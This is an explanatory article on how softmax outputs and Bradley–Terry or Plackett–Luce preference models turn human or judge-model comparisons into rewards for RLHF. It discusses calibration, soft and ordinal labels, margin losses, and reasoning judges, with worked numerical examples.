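# Softmax outputs as reward signals and the calibration of preference models

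## What do softmax, reward and calibration mean?

A preference model is a machine-learning model that scores a text by how much people are likely to prefer it to other texts. Companies that build chatbots train these models on large collections of human judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one", then use the scores as rewards when training the chatbot. The softmax function converts the scores of two answers into a predicted probability that people will choose one over the other. Calibration is how closely these predictions match what people actually choose.

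### From comparisons to a reward

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first take a language model, a program that writes text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and train it until it can answer users' questions. They then show people two possible responses to a prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a preference model (many papers write "reward model") to those choices. The preference model gives every response a score, which is a single raw number with no upper or lower limit. In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model in this step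 the policy and the version it started from the reference policy. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward, called the KL penalty, for drifting away from the reference policy. In some systems, another language model serves as the judge and makes the comparisons instead of people.

People don't read most of what the policy writes during that last step, so the score stands in for human opinion. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective". It is therefore important to know what the score means and how far to trust its size as well as its direction.

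### The softmax

The softmax takes a list of scores, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each, and divides each result by the sum of them all:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose three responses to the same prompt have scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the softmax outputs 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The outputs are all positive, sum to one, and keep the order of the scores. The table below shows how a few simple changes affect them.

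| Scores | Change | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | none | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 12, 11, 10 | add 10 to each | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 4, 2, 0 | multiply each by 2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | divide each by 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |

Adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Only the differences between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero. A response with a score of 12 may be excellent or terrible, and a negative score does not mean the response is bad.

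Multiplying every score by a number greater than one sharpens the output, moving probability towards the top response, while dividing by such a number flattens it. Engineers control this with a temperature, a positive number by which they divide all the scores before applying the softmax. A temperature of 2 produces the last row of the table, and a temperature of 0.5 produces the row above it. As the temperature rises without limit, the three outputs approach one third each, and as it falls towards zero, the top response's probability approaches one. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the responses.

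With only two options the softmax becomes simpler. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of the first score, and what remains depends only on the gap between the two:

$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + e^{b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}} = \sigma(a-b)$$

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. It converts the gap between A's score and B's into the probability that A is preferred to B. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.731, a gap of 2 gives 0.881, and a gap of −1 gives 0.269. Most preference models use this two-option form, which, as Lambert explains, comes from the Bradley–Terry model. That model assumes that the log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's score minus B's.

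The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Widening a gap from 0 to 1 raises the preference probability by 23 percentage points, whereas widening it from 4 to 5 raises the probability by about one. A developer who uses the raw score as the reward gives the policy equal credit for both improvements, while one who uses the preference probability gives it almost no credit for the second.

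### Calibration and accuracy

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate calibration with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8: if the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. As a formula, the requirement is

$$P(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{predicted probability} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

We can test a preference model's calibration by collecting all the pairs in which it gives one response a 0.8 chance of being preferred and checking whether people chose that response in about 80% of them. The model is overconfident if they chose it in only 60% and underconfident if they chose it in 95%. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single comparison can't show it, because a response with a true 80% chance of winning still loses one time in five.

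Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of pairs in which people preferred the response with the higher score. Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Bo, predict people's choices on 200 pairs of responses. They pick the same response in every pair, and they agree on which 100 pairs are close and which 100 are clear. They differ only in the probabilities they assign.

| | Ana's probability | Bo's probability | People chose the backed response |
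|---|---|---|---|
| Close pairs | 0.73 | 0.95 | 73 times in 100 |
| Clear pairs | 0.88 | 0.998 | 88 times in 100 |

Both forecasters are right 161 times out of 200, an accuracy of 80.5%, but only Ana is calibrated. By Bo's own probabilities, he should miss about 5 of the 200 pairs, and he misses 39. Their forecasts differ only in scale. Ana's probabilities correspond to score gaps of 1 and 2, and Bo's to gaps of 3 and 6, so a temperature of 3 would turn Bo's forecasts into Ana's. Accuracy can't reveal this problem, because changing the temperature never changes which response scores higher. Either forecaster can be used to pick the better of two responses, but anyone who treats the numbers as amounts, by averaging them or weighing them against a penalty, will get different answers from Ana's and Bo's.

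Conversely, a forecaster who sees the two responses in random order and always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, makes the same point with spam filters. If 60% of emails are spam, a filter that outputs 0.6 for every email is calibrated but cannot tell one email from another. A second filter assigns 0.95 to 500 emails, of which 400 are spam, and 0.05 to another 500, of which 200 are spam. Its probabilities are badly off, but it separates the two kinds of email far better than the first filter does. The first filter lacks sharpness, the degree to which predictions move away from the overall average. A good preference model needs both sharpness and calibration.

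In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and benchmark accuracy in RLHF reward models. High accuracy is therefore some evidence of good calibration, but some models may, like Bo, be accurate and still poorly calibrated.

### Why summing to one is not enough

The softmax turns any scores, even random ones, into positive numbers that sum to one. Its outputs therefore look like probabilities even when they don't match how often people choose each response. In the first table above, the original, doubled and halved scores produce three different distributions over the same three responses, and at most one of them can match the actual frequencies.

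Any match between the model's outputs and real frequencies comes from training. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that the expected value of this loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities are the true ones. That result concerns an average over all the data that could arise, but a real model trains on a finite sample, so the result doesn't guarantee calibration. A large network can learn to get nearly every training example right and then still lower its loss by scaling up its scores. For example, if a preference model already orders a training pair correctly with a score gap of 2, the loss on that pair is 0.127. Doubling all the scores lowers it to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about either response.

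Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the average confidence of an old five-layer network stayed close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the old network. During training, such a network's error on unseen pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Dividing the 110-layer network's scores by a single well-chosen temperature cut its calibration error to 1.3% without changing any of its predictions, so most of the error came from the scale of the scores, as with Bo. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes overconfident outputs as too "peaky", which a higher temperature corrects; an underconfident model needs a lower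 one. These experiments show that a softmax can be miscalibrated, but they tested classifiers with one right answer per picture, so they don't establish how miscalibrated any given preference model is.

### Four meanings of a "calibrated" reward

Papers on reward use the word "calibrated" in four ways. Thies and colleagues use it for preference probabilities that match observed frequencies, as does *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains AI judges to output the share of annotators who prefer a response. In *InfAlign* (2024), Balashankar, Sun and colleagues use it for a reward that equals a response's rank among the reference policy's outputs for the same prompt. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), Huang, Qiu and colleagues use it for a score from which they have removed the effect of a bias such as length. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) uses it for a policy whose stated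 confidence in its answers matches their quality. From here on, the word has the first meaning unless qualified.

These differences can mislead a reader who applies a result about one usage to another. Balashankar and colleagues compute their reward by drawing 100 responses from the reference policy for each prompt and counting what share of them a new response beats, with ties worth half. The preference model's own scores decide which response wins, and no human choices enter the calculation. The paper proves that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves the reward unchanged, so two preference models whose scores differ by a factor of three, like the forecasts of Ana and Bo, give identical "calibrated" rewards. It also reports that reward models are typically miscalibrated, based on a plot of scores against ranks for ten prompts, in which the points stray from the diagonal. The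 plot shows how the scores are spread out, but not whether predictions of 0.8 come true 80% of the time.

Removing a bias, unlike changing the temperature, can change which response scores higher. Huang and colleagues treat each score as the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus from the average score of responses of similar length and subtract it. Suppose a long response scores 2.5 and a short one 2.0, while responses of those lengths average 1.8 and 1.0. After the subtraction, the long response has 0.7 and the short one 1.0, so the short one now ranks higher. The method assumes that length is unrelated to true quality on average. Where longer answers are better, the subtraction removes part of what the score was supposed to measure. Huang and colleagues test the corrected scores mainly by how well they rank responses and by the policies they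 help to train. Good results on those tests do not show that σ of a corrected gap is a trustworthy probability.

The confidence that the policy expresses to users is separate from the preference model's confidence, but the preference model can still distort it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* traces the overconfidence of RLHF-trained models to reward models that favour responses with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. One proposed remedy, in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), adds a penalty to the reward equal to the distance between the model's probability for its chosen answer and 1 if the answer is correct, or 0 if it is not. The paper acknowledges that this requires known correct answers, which open-ended writing seldom has. A more basic problem is that the penalty pushes the model towards false certainty. If a model is right 70% of the time on some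 kind of question, its average penalty is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 at a confidence of 1. Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, corrects the incentive, because the average penalty is then 0.21 at 0.7 and still 0.30 at 1.

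## How do counts and labels become a reward?

If three people prefer response A and two prefer response B, A's share of the votes is 0.60. Putting the raw counts into a softmax instead gives A σ(1), or about 0.73, because a softmax over two options depends only on the difference between its inputs. If fifty people vote and split 30 to 20, A's share is still 0.60, but the difference is now 10 and the softmax gives 0.99995.

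| Votes for A and B | Share for A | Softmax of the counts | Softmax of their logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 30 and 20 | 0.60 | 0.99995 | 0.60 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 1,002 and 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.88 | 0.5005 |

A share depends on the ratio of the counts, whereas the softmax depends on their difference, which grows with the number of voters even when opinion stays the same. More votes should make us surer of the share without pushing it towards 1. If every possible share was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that most people prefer A is 0.66 after a 3 to 2 vote and about 0.92 after 30 to 20, so the softmax output of 0.99995 is not that probability either.

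Taking logarithms first solves the problem, because the exponential in the softmax undoes the logarithm:

$$\frac{e^{\log n_A}}{e^{\log n_A} + e^{\log n_B}} = \frac{n_A}{n_A + n_B}$$

The same cancellation works for any number of options. Votes of 5, 3 and 2 have logarithms 1.609, 1.099 and 0.693, whose softmax is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Softmax therefore reproduces the vote shares when its inputs are the logarithms of the counts and the temperature is 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares the counts, so a 3 to 2 vote gives the winning option 9/13, or 0.69.

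### Fitting scores to comparisons

A preference model has to score responses that nobody has voted on, so developers can't simply look up a logarithm of votes. They train a network to produce scores whose gaps predict the votes they do have. Write *d* for A's score minus B's, and *s* for the share of voters who chose A. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a share of σ(*d*), and the usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is

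$$L(d) = -s \log \sigma(d) - (1-s)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr).$$

Its slope has a simple form:

$$\frac{dL}{dd} = \sigma(d) - s$$

The slope is the predicted frequency minus the observed one. Take a vote of 7 to 3. At a gap of 0 the model predicts 0.50, the slope is −0.20, and training widens the gap. At a gap of 2 it predicts 0.88, the slope is +0.18, and training narrows it. The loss has a single lowest point, where σ(*d*) equals *s*. Solving for the gap gives

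$$d = \log\frac{s}{1-s} = \log\frac{n_A}{n_B},$$

which for 7 to 3 is log(7/3), or 0.85. This is also the difference between the logarithms of the two counts, so the fitted scores play the same role as the log counts in the table above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

With more than two responses, the scores have to fit several votes at once, which may be impossible. Suppose A beats B by 7 to 3 and B beats C by 7 to 3. Matching both votes exactly would put A 1.69 above C and predict that A wins 84% of the time. If A also beats C by only 7 to 3, no set of scores fits all three votes. The best fit predicts 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C, although people chose the favourite 70% of the time in every pair. The predicted number of wins for each response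 still matches the actual number (14 out of 20 for A). Even a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model can therefore be miscalibrated if people's choices don't follow its assumption.

Many training sets also have only one verdict per pair, so *s* is always 0 or 1. The model can then learn a frequency such as 0.7 only by giving similar gaps to similar pairs whose verdicts differ.

### What happens when the vote is unanimous

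If all five voters choose A, then *s* is 1 and the slope is σ(*d*) − 1, which is negative at every finite gap. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss, and no finite gap minimizes it. The log counts have the same problem, because B's count is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An infinite gap implies that nobody would prefer B, and five votes are poor evidence for that.

A statistician would usually add a prior, an assumption about which shares are plausible before anyone votes. The uniform prior treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaging over the shares that remain plausible after the vote gives an estimate of

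$$\frac{n_A + 1}{n_A + n_B + 2},$$

as though one extra person had voted for each side. A 5 to 0 vote then gives 6/7, or 0.86, and a gap of log 6, or 1.79. A 50 to 0 vote gives 0.98 and a gap of 3.93, so the estimate still approaches certainty as the evidence builds up. The prior also tempers votes that weren't unanimous. It turns 7 to 3 into 0.67, the same estimate it gives for a single vote to none.

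Training a network on single verdicts raises the same problem on every pair. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, note that a target of 1 requires an infinite gap. They show the effect in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate preference model and trains the language model on the comparisons. DPO scores a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing it to the reference policy's. On unseen pairs, the average gap of their seven-billion-parameter DPO model grew moderately for two passes through the data and then rose sharply in the third, while the quality of the model's answers fell. Developers often limit the gap by stopping early. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained their Bradley–Terry models for a single pass because a second one drastically raised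 the loss on held-out pairs. Stopping early keeps gaps finite, but unlike a prior, it doesn't adjust them for how many people voted.

### From pairs to rankings

Annotators sometimes rank several responses instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, and a softmax over the remaining scores gives the probability of each pick. For three responses with scores *a*, *b* and *c*,

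$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}+e^{c}} \times \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+e^{c}}.$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 0.665 and B then beats C with probability 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.486. The reverse ranking has a probability of 0.024. Training again minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the ranking people produced. At each pick, the slope for a response's score is the predicted chance of picking it, minus 1 if it was picked or 0 if it wasn't. The probabilities of all the rankings that place A above B add up to 0.731, the same as Bradley–Terry gives for a gap of 1. C makes no difference because the model's central assumption is that removing an option doesn't change the odds between the others.

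*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same Plackett–Luce formula to rank comparisons instead of responses. A vote records which response won but not how strongly the voter felt, so the method infers strength from signals such as how long the annotator took, assuming that people decide faster when the difference is large. It sorts one annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, uses each comparison's score gap *d* as its score in the formula, and puts a dummy item with a score of 0 at the bottom. With only one comparison, the formula becomes *e*^*d*/(*e*^*d* + 1), which is σ(*d*), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. In simulations where the true scores were known, the method matched Bradley–Terry training using 61% to 83% of the data.

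With several comparisons, though, the response times also affect the gaps, and σ of a gap need not match any voting frequency. The paper's measure of strength, the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, would not reveal a mismatch, because doubling every predicted gap changes every preference probability except 0.5 but leaves the correlation unchanged.

### Why a single score is not a probability

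Adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so scores have no natural zero. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts, and comparison data cannot determine it. The same is true of the Plackett–Luce model. Thies and colleagues write it with positive weights, each the exponential of a score, and note that the data determine the weights only up to a common factor. Multiplying all the weights by a factor is the same as adding a constant to all the scores.

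A response that scores 3 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 1 on another. Applying σ to a single score doesn't fix this. σ(3) is 0.95, which would be the chance of beating a response that scores 0, but the training data doesn't establish how good such a response is. The votes do determine the scale of the scores, because doubling the scores would change the predicted vote shares.

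In practice, the zero point of the scores can shift a long way. Wang and colleagues scored the responses in RewardBench, a test set in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. Their best model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. They advise against using such a model to filter training data by an absolute cut-off, though picking the highest-scoring of ten responses to one prompt is fine. For absolute cut-offs, they recommend a model trained to predict people's ratings of single responses on a scale from 0 to 4, because the ratings fix the zero point. Roitman suggests adding a calibration layer, a fitted step that converts scores into probabilities, wherever a system needs a reliable estimate of confidence in a single response, for instance to decide whether it is safe to show.

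### Using the strength of a preference

Annotators often record how much better the preferred response is, but developers often don't use this information. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that Meta's Llama team collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest. To keep the grades, developers have to change either the label or the loss. In the table, *d* is again A's score minus B's.

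| Method | Loss on a pair that A wins | What σ(*d*) estimates at the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | −log σ(*d*) | the share of votes for A |
| Soft or ordinal label *p* | −*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*) | the average of the labels |
| Margin *m* | −log σ(*d* − *m*) | something more extreme than the share |
| Loss scaled by *m* | −*m* log σ(*d*) | the share weighted by strength |

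How strongly people prefer A to B is different from how likely they are to prefer it. Ten people might all find A slightly better than B, so the share preferring A is 1 even though each preference is weak. On another pair, six people might strongly prefer A and four strongly prefer B, which gives a share of only 0.6. Bradley–Terry uses one number, the score gap, for both strength and frequency, so any method that uses strength to set the gap has to assume some relation between the two.

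#### Soft and ordinal labels

A soft label replaces the 0 or 1 with a target probability *p*. The slope of the loss becomes σ(*d*) − *p*, so the best gap is finite whenever *p* lies strictly between 0 and 1. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give a typical assignment for four grades, from strongest to weakest: 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The corresponding gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. They object that such numbers are arbitrary, and for calibration the objection matters a good deal. The model learns to output 0.95 for the pairs that annotators put in the top grade, whether people would agree on those pairs 95% of the time or 80%. (A judge can supply soft labels too, which raises problems of its own.)

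Liu and colleagues state the condition under which the output is a true preference probability. For any pair, the label *Z*, averaged over annotators, must equal the share of the population that prefers the first response:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response and annotators can answer 1 (better), 0.5 (the same) or 0 (worse). The condition holds if 60% of them answer 1 and 40% answer 0.5, because the average is 0.8. It fails if everyone sees a small difference and answers "the same", because the average is then 0.5 and the model will learn 0.5. To make the condition more plausible, Liu and colleagues suggest defining the grades for annotators, for example by telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. Annotators would then have to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting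 their own, and the paper doesn't test whether they can.

When the condition holds, hard and graded labels have the same best fit, because the loss is linear in the label, but graded labels are less noisy. In the example above, a hard label has a variance of 0.16 around the true 0.8, and the three-grade label has a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a model's capacity to fit noise is never greater with graded labels than with hard ones.

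Their main experiment used no human annotators. They took about 80,000 existing pairs, treated a large preference model's probabilities as the truth, and drew labels from them at four levels of detail. They then trained two small models five times on each kind of label and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 76.7% | 82.4% |
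| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On pairs like those in the training set, the gains were half a percentage point or less. The simulated labels also satisfied the averaging condition by construction, so the experiment shows how well graded labels work in the best case. Real annotators may use the grades differently.

A further experiment varied the proportion of tied pairs among 32,768 training examples and showed how hard labels affect the scale of the scores. With no ties, the Gemma model ordered 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly, yet its loss on them was 6.48, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 0.5. To have such a high loss while getting most pairs right, the model must have produced very large gaps between scores. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the loss fell to 0.60 and accuracy rose slightly,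 to 94.7%. Accuracy on RewardBench rose in some mixtures and fell in others. With only ties, both models collapsed, as expected, since giving every response the same score then fits the data perfectly.

#### Targets made from ratings and votes

Kim and colleagues set the soft label for a pair of responses to σ(γ*m*), where *m* is the difference between their quality ratings and γ is a positive number that the developer chooses. They tried several values of γ and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on validation pairs. For ratings from 1 to 10, this was 2.2 for their two-billion-parameter DPO model and 1.1 for the seven-billion-parameter one. A one-point difference in rating therefore becomes a 90% preference when training the smaller model and a 75% preference when training the larger one. At most one of these targets can match the share of people who prefer the response, because that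 share doesn't depend on which model is being trained.

They applied the same formula to Reddit posts, where *m* is the difference between two replies' net upvotes. This brings back the problem of raw counts. The table shows three of their example pairs, with targets calculated with γ = 0.3, the value they used for the larger model. The last two columns give the probabilities that the trained models assigned to the higher-voted reply.

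| Net votes | Target σ(0.3*m*) | Share of votes | Model trained on soft targets | Model trained on hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 and 140 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 66 and 14 | 0.9999998 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |

The formula treats 142 to 140 as a stronger preference than 4 to 3, although the ratio of votes implies the opposite. About a quarter of the pairs in the full dataset differ by 27 votes or more, which gives them a target of at least 0.9997, in effect a hard label. Using log counts would base the target on the ratio of votes instead of the difference, but a share of Reddit votes is still at best a rough stand-in for a head-to-head result. Readers can vote for both replies or neither, early replies get more votes, and a net count can be zero or negative.

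Even so, the method beat training on hard labels in most of the paper's tests. The seven-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes scored 7.23 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4. With hard labels it scored 6.49, below its 6.84 before any preference training. With training data rated by GPT-4, the difference was small, 7.53 against 7.40. Label smoothing, a common remedy for overconfidence that subtracts the same constant from every target, gave only 7.12, so varying the targets between pairs seems to matter. The training checkpoints were chosen by their MT-Bench scores, which probably inflates all these figures.

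On pairs from older collections of human preferences, the expected calibration error was 0.198 for the DPO model trained on hard labels and 0.097 for the one trained on soft targets. Soft targets evidently brought the probabilities closer to people's choices, but an average error of almost ten percentage points remained. Training on soft targets also raised the RewardBench scores of separate preference models, from 63.6% to 65.7% for the smaller model and from 73.3% to 74.6% for the larger, although the larger model lost six points on reasoning.

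#### Margins and scaled losses

A margin loss subtracts a number *m* from the winner's lead before applying σ. According to Afsharrad and colleagues, the developers of Llama 2 tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades of preference. A pair with a margin of 3 needs a gap of 3 before its loss falls to the level that an ordinary pair has at a gap of 0. This pushes strongly preferred responses further ahead, and it also breaks the link between the gap and the votes. If a share *s* of voters choose A and every vote carries the same margin, the best gap satisfies

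$$s\,\sigma(m-d) = (1-s)\,\sigma(m+d).$$

With no margin, this gives σ(*d*) = *s*, as before. With a share of 0.70, a margin of 1 gives a gap of 1.43 and σ(*d*) = 0.81, and a margin of 3 gives σ(*d*) = 0.96, so the model is overconfident by design. Subtracting the margin afterwards doesn't recover the share. With a margin of 1, A's chance of winning would be 0.61 and B's 0.08, which don't sum to one.

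σ(*d* − *m*) does give valid probabilities for one unusual margin, used in *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) to train preference models for role-playing chatbots. The margin is the log-probability the model itself gives to the winning response minus the log-probability it gives to the losing one, so swapping winner and loser flips its sign. The two values of σ(*d* − *m*), one for each order, therefore sum to one, and at the best fit they equal the vote shares. But σ(*d*) by itself is still wrong whenever the margin isn't zero.

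A scaled loss multiplies the whole loss on a pair by the strength of the preference, which has the same effect as counting a strong preference several times. σ(*d*) is then the weighted share of votes for A. Suppose seven people find A slightly better (weight 1) and three find B much better (weight 3). The weighted vote is 7 to 9, so σ(*d*) is 0.44 and B gets the higher score even though most people prefer A. A developer may want strong feelings to count for more, but σ(*d*) then predicts how people will vote only if strength is unrelated to which side a voter takes. The "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) is a scaled loss despite its name, since it multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10.

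Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on the same data. Three to five annotators judged most pairs on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded to a whole number. They dropped about 10% of pairs because those judgements were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, on which they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, once from scratch and once from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

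| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best in both columns, by 0.7 to 1.2 points, and only it improved on the ratings model alone, which scored 93.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss is less affected by labelling errors, which are more common among slight preferences, and that the margin loss can penalise a model heavily for a correct answer. For example, if people find A much better than B and the model scores A higher by 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94.

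These differences are weak evidence. For every loss, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on RewardBench itself. When they used the three losses to train language models directly by DPO, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Those differences are well within the margin of error. RewardBench also measures only accuracy, so it can't detect the overconfidence that a margin in the loss causes. The filtering probably adds more overconfidence, whichever loss is used. If two annotators judged one response "slightly better" and a third judged the other "slightly better", the average was close to zero and the researchers discarded the pair. Pairs with such two-to-one splits could have trained the model to predict 0.67.

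#### Learning the grades from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues use the ordered logit, a standard statistical model for graded answers, instead of choosing targets, margins or weights by hand. The model divides the range of possible score gaps at a series of thresholds and learns the thresholds together with the scores. For a score gap *d*, the probability that an answer falls at or below a given grade is σ(threshold − *d*), and subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each grade. With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and a gap of 1, the model predicts that 38% of annotators will call A clearly better, 24% will call A slightly better, 20% will call the two equal, 11% will call B slightly better and 8% will call B clearly better.

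This model separates strength from frequency, at least in its output, because it predicts how often people will give each answer. But σ(*d*) no longer always equals the predicted share of people who call A better. In the example, σ(1) is 0.73 but that share is 0.62, because some people declare a tie. The two are equal when there is no tie option and the middle threshold is zero. On held-out data, the method came within one grade of the annotators' answer about 85% of the time, and its benchmark accuracy equalled or exceeded that of the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. Unanimous votes are still a problem. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some set of scores and thresholds puts every training pair in its correct grade, scores and thresholds can grow without limit, and they add a penalty on large values to prevent this.

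## What happens when a language model's own probabilities supply the label or the reward?

A language model uses a softmax to give every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers can use these probabilities in place of human votes. Some ask a judge model which of two responses is better and use the probability of its answer as a soft label. Others train a model by rewarding it for being confident in what it has just written. But the probability that a model will write "A" need not equal the share of people who prefer response A, or the chance that A is correct.

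### A judge's answer as a soft label

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used labels made from a language model's probabilities to train a chatbot to avoid harmful responses, without asking people to label harm. They had the chatbot write two responses to a prompt designed to provoke it. They then showed a judge model the conversation, a principle for choosing the less harmful response, and the two responses marked (A) and (B). The text ended with "The answer is:". They read off the probabilities the judge gave to "(A)" and "(B)", rather than having it write an answer, and divided each by their sum to get the labels.

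Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.30 to "(A)", 0.10 to "(B)", and the rest to other continuations. The soft label for A is then 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Bai and colleagues labelled 182,831 pairs this way, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each pair. They added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward.

Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones, though this was a qualitative impression of the chatbot's responses, not a measured difference. They suspected that soft labels worked better because the labels were already fairly well calibrated. On 438 test comparisons that the researchers had written themselves, the judge's probabilities roughly matched how often it picked the intended response. But each comparison had an intended winner, so the test didn't show that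 a label of 0.75 means three people in four would agree.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that a judge's probabilities are calibrated. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a sentence about drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The model gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure is about 50%. GPT-4o mini often chose whichever colour came first, and Llama-3.1-8B whichever came second. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the total probability on the valid options but concentrated too much of it on one of them. Bai and colleagues took their soft labels from a judge without this training, so their calibration result may not carry over to the chatbots that developers now use as judges.

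Training can reduce the mismatch. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to generate random numbers from stated distributions. On types of distribution left out of training, the distance between the requested distribution and the models' output typically fell by a factor of two to four. Soft targets and single sampled answers worked about equally well, although training on sampled answers took roughly ten times as many steps.

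### Why reasoning pushes the label to 0 or 1

Bai and colleagues also had the judge reason step by step before answering. This made the larger judges noticeably more accurate on the test comparisons, but it pushed nearly all the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The reasoning usually stated which response was better, so the final "(A)" or "(B)" only repeated that conclusion.

Write *x* for the pair and *z* for a piece of reasoning. The judge's overall probability of choosing A is an average over everything it might have written:

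$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, P(A \mid x, z)$$

Suppose a judge's reasoning favours A seven times out of ten, ending with a probability of 0.99 for "(A)", and favours B the other three times, ending with 0.02. The average is 0.70, but any single sample gives either 0.99 or 0.02. The judge's uncertainty now lies in which reasoning it happens to write, so one sample can't reveal it.

Averaging over samples recovers the 0.70, but slowly. In this example, the standard error of the average is 0.20 with five samples and 0.08 with thirty. Bai and colleagues averaged five samples when testing the judge and found a small further improvement in accuracy. When making training labels, they used one sample and clamped the probability, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. Clamping to 20–80% slightly improved the results, and clamping to 40–60% improved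 them further. Without clamping, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

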